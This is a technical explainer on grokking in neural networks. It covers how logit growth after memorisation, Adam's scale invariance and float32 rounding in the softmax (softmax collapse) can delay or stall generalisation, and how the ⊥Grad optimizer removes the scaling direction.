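# Softmax collapse, the slingshot effect and optimizer instability as causes of grokking

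## Background: grokking, cross-entropy, Adam and floating-point numbers

Grokking is the sudden generalisation of a neural network long after it has memorised its training data. Training accuracy reaches 100% early, but test accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples outside the training set, stays near chance for thousands more steps and then rises sharply. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported and named the effect in *Grokking*.

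Many explanations of grokking are based on the network's final solution, such as the size of its weights or the features it has learned. Two others place the cause in the training procedure. The first concerns the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam can cause violent jumps in the loss late in training. The second concerns the softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. Rounding errors in the softmax can stop learning after the network has memorised the training data. Understanding either explanation requires some knowledge of the standard task, the loss function, the optimizer and how computers store numbers.

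### The modular arithmetic task

In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers wrap round at 97, like hours on a clock, so 90 + 10 = 3. Power and colleagues wrote out every equation of the form a ∘ b = c for an operation such as addition or division, trained a small transformer (a network architecture that processes sequences of symbols) on a random subset, and tested it on the rest. They gave each number its own abstract symbol, so the network had to learn any structure, such as the order of the numbers, from the equations. Memorising the training equations does not help with the test equations, where guessing gives about 1% accuracy.

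In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the equations for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps (updates of the weights). Test accuracy barely moved until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million steps to catch up. To show how late generalisation can come, they switched off weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero and which they used in most of their other experiments. The most famous example of grokking therefore comes from Adam without weight decay, the setting where the numerical problems are worst.

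Much later work uses addition modulo 113, which has 113² = 12,769 pairs of inputs. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, use a common set-up in which 40% of the pairs (about 5,100) are for training and the other 60% for testing. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained on 30% with weight decay, and their networks generalised after around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. They saw grokking when they trained on 30% to 50% of the pairs. With 60% or more, the network generalised at once, and with 10% or 20% it had not generalised after 40,000 epochs.

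Grokking also occurs outside such tables. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found it in Gaussian processes and linear regression. Linear regression has no softmax, so a fault in the softmax cannot explain every case. The numerical account can apply only to cases that use a softmax, which include most of the modular arithmetic experiments.

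### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

For each class, meaning each possible answer, the network puts out an unnormalised score, the logit. Addition modulo 113 has 113 classes and hence 113 logits. The softmax turns the logits z into probabilities q that sum to 1:

qₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so software can subtract the largest logit before exponentiating to prevent overflow. *DeepStability* (Kloberdanz, Kloberdanz and Le, 2022) shows that with logits of 10, 100 and 1,000, a direct implementation overflows the usual number format and returns meaningless values, while one that subtracts first returns 0, 0 and 1. Every standard library does this subtraction, but it does not fix the rounding problem relevant to grokking.

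Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class t: L = −log qₜ. It is small when the network is confident and right. Training needs the gradient of this loss, which is the list of its slopes with respect to each logit. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, write the gradient in its standard form,

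g = q − p

where p is the target: 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Both q and p sum to 1, so the entries of g must sum to zero.

If three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, their softmax probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. When the first class is correct, subtracting the target (1, 0, 0) gives the gradient (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090), whose entries sum to zero. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the correct logit up with strength 0.335 and the two wrong logits down with the same combined strength. In exact arithmetic, the gradient entries sum to zero for any number of classes and any logits.

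The margin measures how far ahead the correct class is. It is the correct class's logit minus the log-sum-exp of all the others:

m = zₜ − log Σ exp(zⱼ), summing over j ≠ t

In the example, the margin is m = 2 − log(e + 1) ≈ 0.69. The loss depends on the logits only through m, L = log(1 + exp(−m)), and the gradient on the correct logit is −exp(−m) / (1 + exp(−m)). When the margin is large, both are very nearly exp(−m) in size. Barron and colleagues test the logits 9, −9 and −9, which give a margin of about 17.3 and an exact gradient of roughly (−3.05, 1.52, 1.52) × 10⁻⁸. The predicted class is the same as before, but the gradient is about ten million times smaller. In exact arithmetic, the cross-entropy gradient never reaches zero, however confident the network becomes.

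Some papers, including *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), use a simpler quantity, the gap between the correct logit and the largest wrong one. This gap is never smaller than the margin, and with 113 classes it can exceed the margin by up to log 112 ≈ 4.7, which is enough to affect comparisons of thresholds across papers.

### Adam and AdamW

Plain gradient descent changes each weight θ by −ηg, where g now stands for the slope of the loss with respect to that weight and η is the learning rate. A gradient a thousand times smaller gives a step a thousand times smaller. Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, works differently. For every weight it keeps two running averages, one of the gradient (the first moment, here u) and one of the squared gradient (the second moment, v):

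u ← β₁u + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam divides them by 1 − β₁ⁿ and 1 − β₂ⁿ after n steps. With the corrected values û and v̂, the update is

θ ← θ − η û / (√v̂ + ε)

The constant ε, 10⁻⁸ by default, keeps the divisor away from zero. Experiments on grokking commonly use η = 10⁻³, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.98.

If we ignore ε, multiplying all gradients by a constant changes nothing, because the constant appears above and below the line and cancels. Kingma and Ba list this invariance among Adam's advantages. Its consequence after memorisation is that Adam goes on taking full-sized steps along gradients that have almost vanished. For a gradient that has held the same value for a long time, û = g and √v̂ = |g|, and the size of the step is η|g| / (|g| + ε):

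| Size of gradient | Step, gradient descent | Step, Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹¹ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹³ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

Adam's steps shrink in proportion to the gradient only when the gradient falls below ε. This can stop learning even without rounding errors. Prieto and colleagues found runs in which too large an ε stopped grokking before softmax collapse occurred.

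The second moment v also depends on past gradients. If a weight's gradients suddenly drop to zero, each step multiplies v by β₂, and at β₂ = 0.98 its square root halves about every 69 steps. The factor that multiplies the first moment, η / (√v̂ + ε), grows as v shrinks, up to a ceiling of η/ε, which is 100,000 at the usual settings. A weight whose gradients have been near zero for a while is therefore very sensitive to the next nonzero gradient.

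AdamW adds weight decay:

θ ← θ − η (û / (√v̂ + ε) + λθ)

The older practice was to add a penalty on squared weights to the loss, so the term λθ became part of g and went through Adam's division. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) pointed out that this is not equivalent to weight decay for adaptive optimizers, and moved the term outside the division, which gives AdamW. When a weight's gradients are far below ε, Adam without a penalty practically stops moving it, but AdamW still pulls it towards zero at full strength because the pull does not depend on the gradient. With η = 10⁻³ and λ = 1, this pull shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step, which would halve the weights in about 700 steps if no gradient updates opposed it.

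### Floating-point numbers

Computers store real numbers in a form like scientific notation, with a sign, a significand that holds the leading digits, and an exponent that sets the position of the point. The float32 format, common in these experiments, has a significand of 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Its relative accuracy is therefore about the same for large and small numbers, but its absolute accuracy is finer for small ones. Neighbouring float32 numbers are 2⁻²³ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart just above 1, and about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart near 10⁻⁸. Float32 can store 10⁻⁸ accurately on its own, as roughly 1.342 × 2⁻²⁷, and it keeps its full relative accuracy down to about 10⁻³⁸.

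Adding 10⁻⁸ to 1 in float32 gives exactly 1. To add two numbers, the processor lines up their exponents, which here shifts the digits of the smaller number 27 binary places to the right. A float32 significand has only 23 places after the point. The exact sum, 1.00000001, falls between two consecutive float32 numbers, 1 and about 1.00000012, and the processor rounds it to 1, the nearer of the two. Prieto and colleagues call this loss of the smaller number an absorption error.

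They and Liu and colleagues both put the float32 threshold at 2⁻²³, the distance from 1 to the next larger float32 number. This is twice the actual threshold, because processors normally round to the nearest representable number. Adding anything up to 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 has no effect, while an addend between 2⁻²⁴ and 2⁻²³ is rounded up. The factor of two doesn't change the mechanism, but it does explain small disagreements between published thresholds. By the same rule, the limit is about 0.0039 in bf16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant binary digits, and about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in float64, which has 53.

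The order of floating-point operations matters. In float32, (1 + 10⁻⁸) − 1 is zero, but (1 − 1) + 10⁻⁸ is 10⁻⁸. Kloberdanz and colleagues, who studied the code histories of PyTorch and TensorFlow, stress that mathematically equivalent formulas can differ in numerical stability. When a network is confident, the denominator of its softmax adds very small terms to 1, and the resulting absorption error is called softmax collapse.

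Absorption can also happen when the optimizer updates the weights. The nearest representable numbers to a weight of 0.7 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ away, so the gradient-descent step of 10⁻¹¹ in the table above would not change it. Prieto and colleagues observed this in a network they trained on modular addition with stochastic gradient descent. As the gradients shrank, a growing share of the updates failed to change the weights. Adam mostly avoids this problem because its steps are larger.

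### The delay, the stall and the spikes

Discussions of grokking often confuse three things that a training curve can show. The first is the delay, which is the number of training steps between memorisation of the training set and generalisation. It was nearly a million steps in the division run of Power and colleagues and around 10,000 in the addition runs of Nanda and colleagues. A delay does not imply a floating-point error, since the gradients may be small but accurate throughout.

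In a stall, test accuracy stops improving because rounding has removed the useful gradients, and it may never recover without intervention. When Prieto and colleagues trained a network on 40% of the modulo-113 pairs with no weight decay, it memorised them but its test accuracy stayed at chance. The accuracy curve alone is not enough to tell a stall from a long delay. If the division run had ended at 50,000 steps, the network would have appeared to memorise without generalising. To distinguish a stall from a delay, one has to inspect the gradients, or change the floating-point precision and see whether learning resumes.

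The spikes are sudden jumps in the training loss, long after it has fallen close to zero, during which the network misclassifies examples it had already learned. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) repeated the division experiment with Adam and no weight decay. They named the cycle around each spike the slingshot effect, and found that grokking without explicit regularisation occurred almost exclusively alongside it. However, Nanda and colleagues had many one-layer networks that grokked under weight decay with no spikes. So networks can grok without spikes, at least with weight decay, and seeing both in one run does not establish that one caused the other.

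Rounding is a possible cause of the delay, the stall and the spikes. An experimenter can test this by computing the loss in float64, or by rewriting the formula so that it never adds a very small number to 1, and seeing which of the three disappear when the task, network and optimizer stay the same.

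## Why logits keep growing after memorisation, and what happens when they are stopped

Rounding errors in the softmax occur only when the margin is large, and margins become large because the logits keep growing after the network has memorised the training set. This growth lowers the loss without changing any prediction. It would also happen in exact arithmetic, because it follows from the form of cross-entropy and the way logits depend on weights.

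### Larger logits, lower loss

Suppose a network classifies every training example correctly, so that the correct logit zₜ is always the largest. With the margin written out, the cross-entropy loss is

L = log(1 + Σ exp(zⱼ − zₜ)), summing over j ≠ t

Every difference zⱼ − zₜ is negative, so multiplying every logit by a constant c > 1 makes these differences more negative and lowers the loss on every training example. The order of the logits stays the same, so no prediction changes on the training or test set.

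With logits 2, 1 and 0 and the first class correct, the loss is 0.41. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 reduces it to 0.14. If the second class were correct, doubling the logits would raise the loss from 1.41 to 2.14. Misclassified training examples therefore restrain the size of the logits, but no such examples remain at 100% training accuracy.

Prieto and colleagues define naïve loss minimisation as a change to the weights that lowers the training loss while multiplying the logits for every possible input by the same constant c > 1.

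Changing the weights in this way is easy for many networks. Take a network without bias terms that alternates weight matrices with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero. If we multiply one matrix by c > 0, its outputs grow by a factor of c, and the ReLU and the later layers pass that factor on. Multiplying all the weights θ of a network with D weight matrices therefore gives

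f(cθ; x) = c^D f(θ; x)

A function with this property is homogeneous of degree D. Prieto and colleagues ran many of their experiments on a network with two hidden layers, which has three weight matrices. Without biases, scaling up all its weights by 1% would scale up every logit by about 3%. The direction of naïve loss minimisation is therefore the direction of the weight vector.

Gradient descent does move the weights that way. Differentiating the equation above with respect to c, at c = 1, gives θ·∇zₖ = D zₖ for each logit. Combining this with the cross-entropy gradient q − p gives, for one example,

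θ·∇L = D (Σ qₖzₖ − zₜ)

The sum is a weighted average of the logits, so it is smaller than the largest logit zₜ, and the whole expression is negative. Gradient descent moves against ∇L, so each step has a component pointing outward along θ. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, the weight norm ‖θ‖ (the length of the weight vector) must grow.

Networks with bias terms or skip connections are not exactly homogeneous, and transformers are only approximately homogeneous. But in all the models that Prieto and colleagues used, the last layer is homogeneous on its own, so scaling up that layer is enough to make the logits grow.

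### The direction also improves, but slowly

The gradient usually has a second component, perpendicular to the weights, which turns the weight vector. In a homogeneous network, only turning can change a prediction. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry et al., 2017), which predates the first report of grokking, shows where this turning leads for a linear classifier. If some linear classifier can fit all the training data, gradient descent on the logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy) drives the weight norm to infinity. The direction of the weights converges to the maximum-margin separator, which keeps the closest training examples as far from the decision boundary as possible.

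This could explain why a network that already fits its training data later generalises. When there are more input dimensions than examples, infinitely many directions fit the data, and some generalise much better than others. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that standard theory gives better guarantees for classifiers with a large margin relative to their norm.

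A classifier with two weights can show how slowly the weight vector turns. Its logits are w·x and 0, so the margin for an example of the first class is w·x. The only training example, x = (2, 1), belongs to the first class, and training has reached w = (3, 4). The margin is 10 and the norm of w is 5. A test example, (1, −1), also belongs to the first class, but its logit is 3 − 4 = −1, so the classifier gets it wrong. The maximum-margin direction is that of the training example, (2, 1), and weights in that direction would classify the test example correctly.

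Gradient descent can only add multiples of x to the weights. We can therefore write them as

w = a(2, 1) + (−1, 2)

where a starts at 2. The second part is perpendicular to x and never changes, so the direction improves only because a grows. The test example becomes correct when a passes 3. By then the margin, 5a, has risen from 10 to 15 and the gradient has shrunk by a factor of about 150. With a learning rate of 1, this takes about 650,000 steps.

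Finite precision limits this process. In float32, rounding sets the gradient of the correct class to zero at a margin of about 16.6 (softmax collapse), which corresponds to a ≈ 3.3 here. A test example that needed a = 4 would stay wrong forever, although gradient descent in exact arithmetic would eventually correct it.

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the theory to deeper networks. It relates training to the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. At a candidate solution, the weight vector is a sum, with non-negative coefficients, of the gradients of the smallest margins. Late in training, the examples with the smallest margins also dominate the gradient of the loss, so the loss gradient should line up with the weights as the network approaches such a solution. A candidate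 solution meets conditions that are necessary but not sufficient for a maximum margin, so the network may settle on one that is not the best. *Position* (2026), a paper about research practice in machine learning, reports that Lyu and Li also saw the normalised margin (the margin corrected for the weight norm) keep growing in networks trained on images.

The theory applies less directly to most grokking experiments, because they use Adam. Soudry and colleagues stress that their result is specific to gradient descent and that Adam changes the direction the weights tend towards. In the two-weight example, the gradient is proportional to (2, 1), but Adam's rescaling makes both weights move by nearly the same amount. The difference between them stays close to −1, and the test example stays misclassified. At a learning rate of 10⁻³, the margin passes 16.6 after two or three thousand steps, so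 the classifier stalls.

### How strongly real networks scale their logits

Prieto and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the weight updates and the direction of naïve loss minimisation. A value of 1 means the update only scales the weights. After memorisation, the similarity rose quickly in networks with and without bias terms, and reached 0.9 in the output layers. In a one-layer transformer, it was highest in the matrices that turn input symbols into vectors and vectors into logits, but was still substantial in the layers between them.

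When an update has a cosine of 0.9 with the scaling direction, the perpendicular part, which turns the weights, is still √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 44% of the update's length. If scaling slowed turning only by taking up part of each step, removing it and restoring the step's length would speed up turning by a factor of 2.3, which is too little to explain delays of many thousands of steps.

Two other effects add to the delay. A step perpendicular to the weights turns them by an angle of roughly the step's length divided by ‖θ‖, so turning slows as the norm grows. Under plain gradient descent, the steps also shrink with the gradient, which Prieto and colleagues describe as a fall in the effective learning rate. Adam compensates for the shrinking gradient but not for the growing norm.

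Lyu and Li's theory also predicts this alignment for a network close to a maximum-margin solution. A high cosine similarity therefore shows that the updates mostly scale the weights, but not whether the weights still have to change direction substantially.

Prieto and colleagues also argue that this happens so early in grokking tasks because the tasks are easy to memorise. Inputs for modular addition usually represent each number as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that number's position and zeros elsewhere, so two numbers modulo 113 give an input with 226 entries. They replaced each one-hot vector with a random binary vector of 14 entries, which reduced the input to 28. Training and test accuracy then rose together without regularisation.

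So the delay does not come from modular addition alone. The experiment fits the view that harder memorisation postpones the runaway growth of the logits until the network has learned to generalise. However, the new inputs also shrink the first weight matrix by a factor of eight and make different numbers share features. We would also expect this result if networks generalise when memorisation becomes too difficult.

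### ⊥Grad: removing the scaling direction

A more direct test is to take scaling out of the updates. Prieto and colleagues designed ⊥Grad (pronounced "ortho-grad") for this purpose. It subtracts from the gradient g = ∇L its component along the current weights:

g⊥ = g − (θ·g / θ·θ) θ

The update is then θ ← θ − ηg⊥. To see that it still lowers the loss, split the gradient into g = g⊥ + g∥, where g∥ is parallel to θ. The two parts are perpendicular, so g·g⊥ = ‖g⊥‖². For a small learning rate η, the change in the loss is

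−η g·g⊥ = −η‖g⊥‖²

This is negative unless g⊥ is zero. For losses whose gradient does not change too abruptly, Hedges (2025) proved in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration* that ⊥Grad with a small enough fixed learning rate converges to a point where the gradient is parallel to the weights. From there, a small step can lower the loss of a homogeneous network only by scaling the logits.

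In the two-weight example, the descent direction is (2, 1), and its projection onto w = (3, 4) is

((2×3 + 1×4) / 25) × (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6)

The remainder, (0.8, −0.6), is perpendicular to w because 0.8×3 − 0.6×4 = 0. The cosine between the full step and the weights is 0.89, close to the highest values that Prieto and colleagues measured. Moving along (1.2, 1.6) raises the margin by 4 units and moving along (0.8, −0.6) raises it by 1, so scaling provides 80% of the immediate fall in the loss. But scaling also makes the model more confident in its wrong answer on the test example, while the perpendicular part corrects that answer.

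The formula above leaves out a step that affects the results. Hedges, who followed the implementation of Prieto and colleagues, describes a version that projects the gradient layer by layer and then rescales it to its original length. The ⊥Grad port in the open-source library pytorch_optimizer, whose source code appears in the library's *Optimizers* documentation, does the same for each weight tensor separately and then passes the result to the base optimizer.

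Projecting each tensor separately is stricter than projecting all weights as one vector. In a homogeneous network, scaling up any single layer scales the logits. If the weights were projected as one vector, one layer could still grow while another shrinks, raising the logits without changing the total norm.

The stretching speeds up turning, by a factor of 2.2 in the example, but it removes the guarantee of convergence because, near a point where the gradient is parallel to the weights, it magnifies a tiny perpendicular remainder to the length of the full gradient. Hedges suspects that the version with stretching often fails to converge at a fixed learning rate. He found no significant difference between the versions with and without stretching in ten runs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, but that experiment did not involve grokking.

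Adam applies its averaging and division after the projection, so its final step is generally no longer perpendicular to the weights. In the example, Adam turns the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) into a step proportional to (1, −1), whose cosine with w is −0.14. This step points slightly inward and reduces the norm, but with other weights it could point outward.

Later optimizers address this. *Decoupled Orthogonal Dynamics*, an anonymous workshop submission, introduces AdamO, which projects Adam's running average and its final step as well as the gradient. *Regularizing Optimizer Updates via Feasible-Set Projection* removes any outward component from the finished update and leaves the gradient unchanged. ⊥AdamW, the AdamW version of ⊥Grad, has no such correction in the implementations described above, so ⊥SGD, the version based on plain gradient descent, is the cleaner test of naïve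 loss minimisation.

The table compares the methods on the two-weight example, in exact arithmetic and starting from w = (3, 4).

| Method | Learning rate | Steps until the test example is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 | about 650,000 |
| ⊥Grad, no stretching | 1 | about 26,000 |
| ⊥Grad, with stretching | 1 | about 9,800 |
| Adam | 10⁻³ | still wrong when the margin passes 16.6 |
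| Adam after the ⊥Grad projection | 10⁻³ | about 500 |

Most of ⊥Grad's advantage over gradient descent comes from keeping the margin small. Gradient descent has to raise the margin to 15, where gradients are tiny, while ⊥Grad reaches the same prediction at a margin of 10.6.

### Results of ⊥Grad on grokking and ordinary tasks

Prieto and colleagues trained a transformer on subtraction modulo 113 with ⊥SGD and no weight decay, and it reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations. In this setting, networks without weight decay usually make no progress on the test set. Models trained with ⊥AdamW also generalised without first overfitting.

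They then compared ⊥Grad with weight decay, the standard way to induce grokking, on a network learning modular addition. Stronger weight decay shortened the delay before generalisation up to a point, but with a coefficient of 8 the network no longer generalised fully. ⊥Grad generalised sooner than the best weight decay they tried. The networks with weight decay memorised the training set before they generalised, whereas with ⊥Grad training and test accuracy reached 100% at almost the same time.

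The benefit mostly disappeared on ordinary tasks. Prieto and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the language model GPT-2 Small on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The scores are percentage accuracies with standard deviations. For WikiText-103, a prediction counts as correct if the right token is among the model's top five.

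| Dataset | Standard training | ⊥Grad |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.17 ± 0.2 | 87.22 ± 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.98 ± 0.4 | 62.69 ± 0.1 |
| ImageNet | 69.33 ± 0.04 | 68.95 ± 0.03 |
| WikiText-103 | 60.48 ± 0.04 | 59.64 ± 0.04 |

⊥Grad gained 2.7 points on CIFAR-100, made no difference on CIFAR-10, and lost slightly on the two larger datasets. The effects on images may be small partly because ResNet18 normally uses batch normalisation, which makes the output of most layers independent of the size of their weights. Such layers are homogeneous of degree 0, so by the formula for θ·∇L their gradient is already perpendicular to their weights, and the projection does not change it.

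Hedges got a similar result with a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training data. Over 20 runs, ⊥Grad and standard training had almost the same test accuracy (75.27% and 75.18%), but ⊥Grad lowered the average largest logit from 13.58 to 13.03. In a wider network, the largest logit fell from 12.11 to 8.68, again with no significant change in accuracy. The smaller logits made these networks less overconfident. When Hedges trained for 1,000 epochs instead of 100, standard training reached 70.5% and ⊥Grad 65.8%, though this was a single run.

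*Orthogonal Gradient Constraints Shape Noisy-Label Memorization Dynamics* (Mai, 2026) used ⊥Grad with Adam on 500 handwritten digits, 30% of them with wrong labels. In a small convolutional network, ⊥Grad raised test accuracy from 52.2% to 69.0% but lowered training accuracy from 96.8% to 71.2%, which means it hindered memorisation. On 48,000 digits, the gradients were already nearly perpendicular to the weights, so the projection barely changed their direction.

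### Why weight decay works only after a delay

Weight decay also opposes growth along θ, so Prieto and colleagues had to explain why networks trained with it still memorise first and generalise later. They treat it as a penalty on squared weights, which for plain gradient descent is equivalent. Training then minimises

L + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

At first the weights are small and scaling them up lowers L by more than it raises the penalty, so the norm grows. As the margins increase, further scaling lowers L by less and less. The two effects cancel when

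−θ·∇L = λ‖θ‖²

From then on, scaling the weights no longer lowers the total, and only changing their direction does. Prieto and colleagues observed both phases in training. At first the classification loss fell while the penalty rose, and later both fell. In a two-dimensional plot of the loss, a network with weight decay at first followed the same path as one without it, and its test loss rose, but it later changed direction. The network trained with ⊥SGD moved towards lower training and test loss from the start.

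The balance also prevents the gradient from vanishing. The left-hand side of the equation is at most ‖θ‖‖∇L‖, so ‖∇L‖ must be at least λ‖θ‖. With enough weight decay, training stays away from the margins at which rounding removes the gradient.

In the two-weight example, a penalty with λ = 10⁻³ corrects the test example after about 800 steps of gradient descent. Over the first 200 steps, the norm of the weights falls by 17%, but their direction changes by only about 0.3 degrees. Then the gradient becomes large enough to maintain the useful part of w while the rest decays. Here weight decay is faster than ⊥Grad with plain gradient descent, the reverse of what Prieto and colleagues found in real networks. The example starts with a margin of 10, and ⊥Grad cannot undo growth that has already happened, whereas in their experiments it was active from the first step.

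This account explains why generalisation has to wait for the norm to settle, but probably not the full length of the delay. *Decoupled Orthogonal Dynamics* includes a run of AdamW on addition modulo 97, with a learning rate of 10⁻³ and λ = 1, in which test accuracy passed 95% at epoch 2,508. At five or six steps per epoch, that is more than 12,000 steps. Weight decay at these settings can halve the weights in about 700 steps, so the norm could have settled long before the network generalised. If it did, most of the delay was due to the weights slowly changing direction. Prieto and colleagues also leave open why generalisation is so sudden, though they suggest that the effect of weight decay on the effective learning rate may be part of the answer.

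### Logit scaling or weight norm?

⊥Grad removes the scaling direction, but in doing so it also nearly fixes the weight norm. For a step exactly perpendicular to the weights, Mai gives the identity

‖θ − ηg⊥‖² = ‖θ‖² + η²‖g⊥‖²

If each step is 1% as long as the initial weight vector, 400 perpendicular steps increase the norm by 2%, while 400 outward steps multiply it by five. Some theories hold that a network generalises when its weight norm lies in a suitable range, and they also predict that ⊥Grad shortens the delay if the initial norm is suitable. The success of ⊥Grad therefore does not show whether the direction of the steps or the weight norm matters.

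This result is harder to reconcile with theories in which the norm has to fall, because ⊥SGD generalised within 400 iterations and, by the identity, a perpendicular step can never reduce the norm. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) provides separate evidence that the norm need not fall. Its networks, trained with Adam and no weight decay, grokked modular addition and subtraction while their norm rose throughout. The objection is weaker against *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025), which attributes grokking to a gradual reduction of the norm among solutions with zero loss. That theory fits squared error better than cross-entropy, which never reaches zero with finite weights in exact arithmetic.

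In practice, the norm does not always stay fixed under ⊥Grad either. In Hedges's experiments on CIFAR-10, the final norm was 79.69 with standard training and 79.72 with ⊥Grad. In Mai's runs on 48,000 digits, ⊥Grad with Adam ended with larger norms than Adam alone. One would have to measure the norm in each grokking run before attributing the result to it.

Limiting the logits while leaving the weights free separates the two explanations better. Prieto and colleagues did this by adding a penalty on the size of the logits to the loss, and the networks grokked without weight decay. This is evidence that the stall comes from the logits rather than the weight norm. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the delay, since the networks still generalised late.

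Naïve loss minimisation is guaranteed to lower the loss only when the network classifies every training example correctly. Networks trained with ⊥Grad reached that point at about the same time as they generalised, so they never went through the phase in which the logits are supposed to keep growing. ⊥Grad may have helped partly by making memorisation harder, as it did in Mai's experiment and as the 14-entry inputs did in modular addition. Switching ⊥Grad on only after a network had memorised its training data would test the role of logit growth more directly.

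Unlimited logit growth cannot explain the delay in every case of grokking, because it does not occur under squared error. Squared error compares the logits with fixed targets, so logits that grow too large raise the loss. Prieto and colleagues use this fact to explain why shallow networks trained with squared error can grok without regularisation, but those networks still generalise late.

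## Softmax collapse: how rounding removes the gradient of the correct class

As the logits grow, rounding eventually sets the gradient of the correct class to exactly zero, an error that Prieto and colleagues named softmax collapse. They argue that it causes the stall, because the network still needs that gradient to generalise.

### The computation, step by step

To compute cross-entropy, standard libraries subtract the largest logit from each logit, take exponentials, add them up and take the logarithm of the sum. For the gradient, they divide each exponential by the sum and subtract the target. The table shows these steps for the logits 9, −9 and −9, with the first class correct.

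| Step | Exact result | Result in float32 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the largest logit | 0, −18, −18 | 0, −18, −18 |
| Exponentiate | 1, 1.52 × 10⁻⁸, 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 1, 1.52 × 10⁻⁸, 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Sum | 1.0000000305 | 1 |
| Logarithm of the sum (the loss) | 3.05 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Divide by the sum (probabilities) | 0.9999999695, 1.52 × 10⁻⁸, 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 1, 1.52 × 10⁻⁸, 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Subtract the target (gradient) | −3.05 × 10⁻⁸, 1.52 × 10⁻⁸, 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 0, 1.52 × 10⁻⁸, 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ |

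The error occurs in the sum. When the correct logit is the largest, its exponential is exactly 1 and those of the other classes add up to exp(−m), where m is the margin, so the sum is 1 + exp(−m). Here exp(−m) is 3.05 × 10⁻⁸, below the float32 limit of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the sum rounds to 1. The later steps introduce no further error, since the logarithm of 1 is 0 and 1 − 1 is 0.

The wrong classes keep their gradients because their exponentials stay in the numerator, where they are not added to 1 and rounded away. The gradient entries then no longer sum to zero, which matters for the loss spikes. The wrong classes' gradients disappear only when they underflow, meaning they become too small for the format's exponent. Liu and colleagues calculate that in float32 this takes a gap of about 103 between the largest and the smallest logit. Softmax collapse happens much earlier because the significand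 has a limited number of digits.

Subtracting the largest logit prevents overflow, which in float32 begins at exponents of about 88.7, because no exponent is then above zero. But the subtraction divides all the exponentials by the same number, so their ratios don't change. The term for the correct class is still exp(m) times as large as all the others together, and a 24-bit significand is too short to hold both in their sum.

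Numerical analysts knew about this rounding error before anyone connected it with grokking. Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019), in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, point out that when z is very small, 1 + z rounds to 1, so the computed logarithm is zero although the true value is close to z. They recommend the library function log1p, which computes log(1 + z) without forming the sum. They consider forming the sum safe for the softmax itself, because a tiny z hardly affects the result.

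Rounding barely changes the probability of the correct class, but it removes the gradient. In the example, the computed probability is 1 instead of 0.9999999695, a relative error of 3 × 10⁻⁸. The gradient is the difference between this probability and 1. Subtracting 1 leaves only the part that rounding has already discarded, so the computed gradient is 0, an error of 100%.

### Where the precision cliff lies

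The margin at which collapse begins follows from the spacing of floating-point numbers. Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, gives the derivation. In a format with b significant binary digits, an addend to 1 disappears if it is smaller than 2^(−b), half the distance to the next number. Collapse therefore requires

exp(−m) < 2^(−b), or m > b ln 2

The last column of the table shows how far the correct logit must exceed each wrong one when there are 113 classes and all the wrong logits are equal.

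| Format | Significant binary digits | Margin at collapse | Gap to each of 112 equal wrong logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 8 | 5.5 | 10.3 |
| float16 | 11 | 7.6 | 12.3 |
| float32 | 24 | 16.6 | 21.4 |
| float64 | 53 | 36.7 | 41.5 |

Each additional binary digit of precision adds only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the logit gap at which the correct class's gradient rounds to zero. Float64 has more than twice as many digits as float32, but this raises the threshold by about 20.

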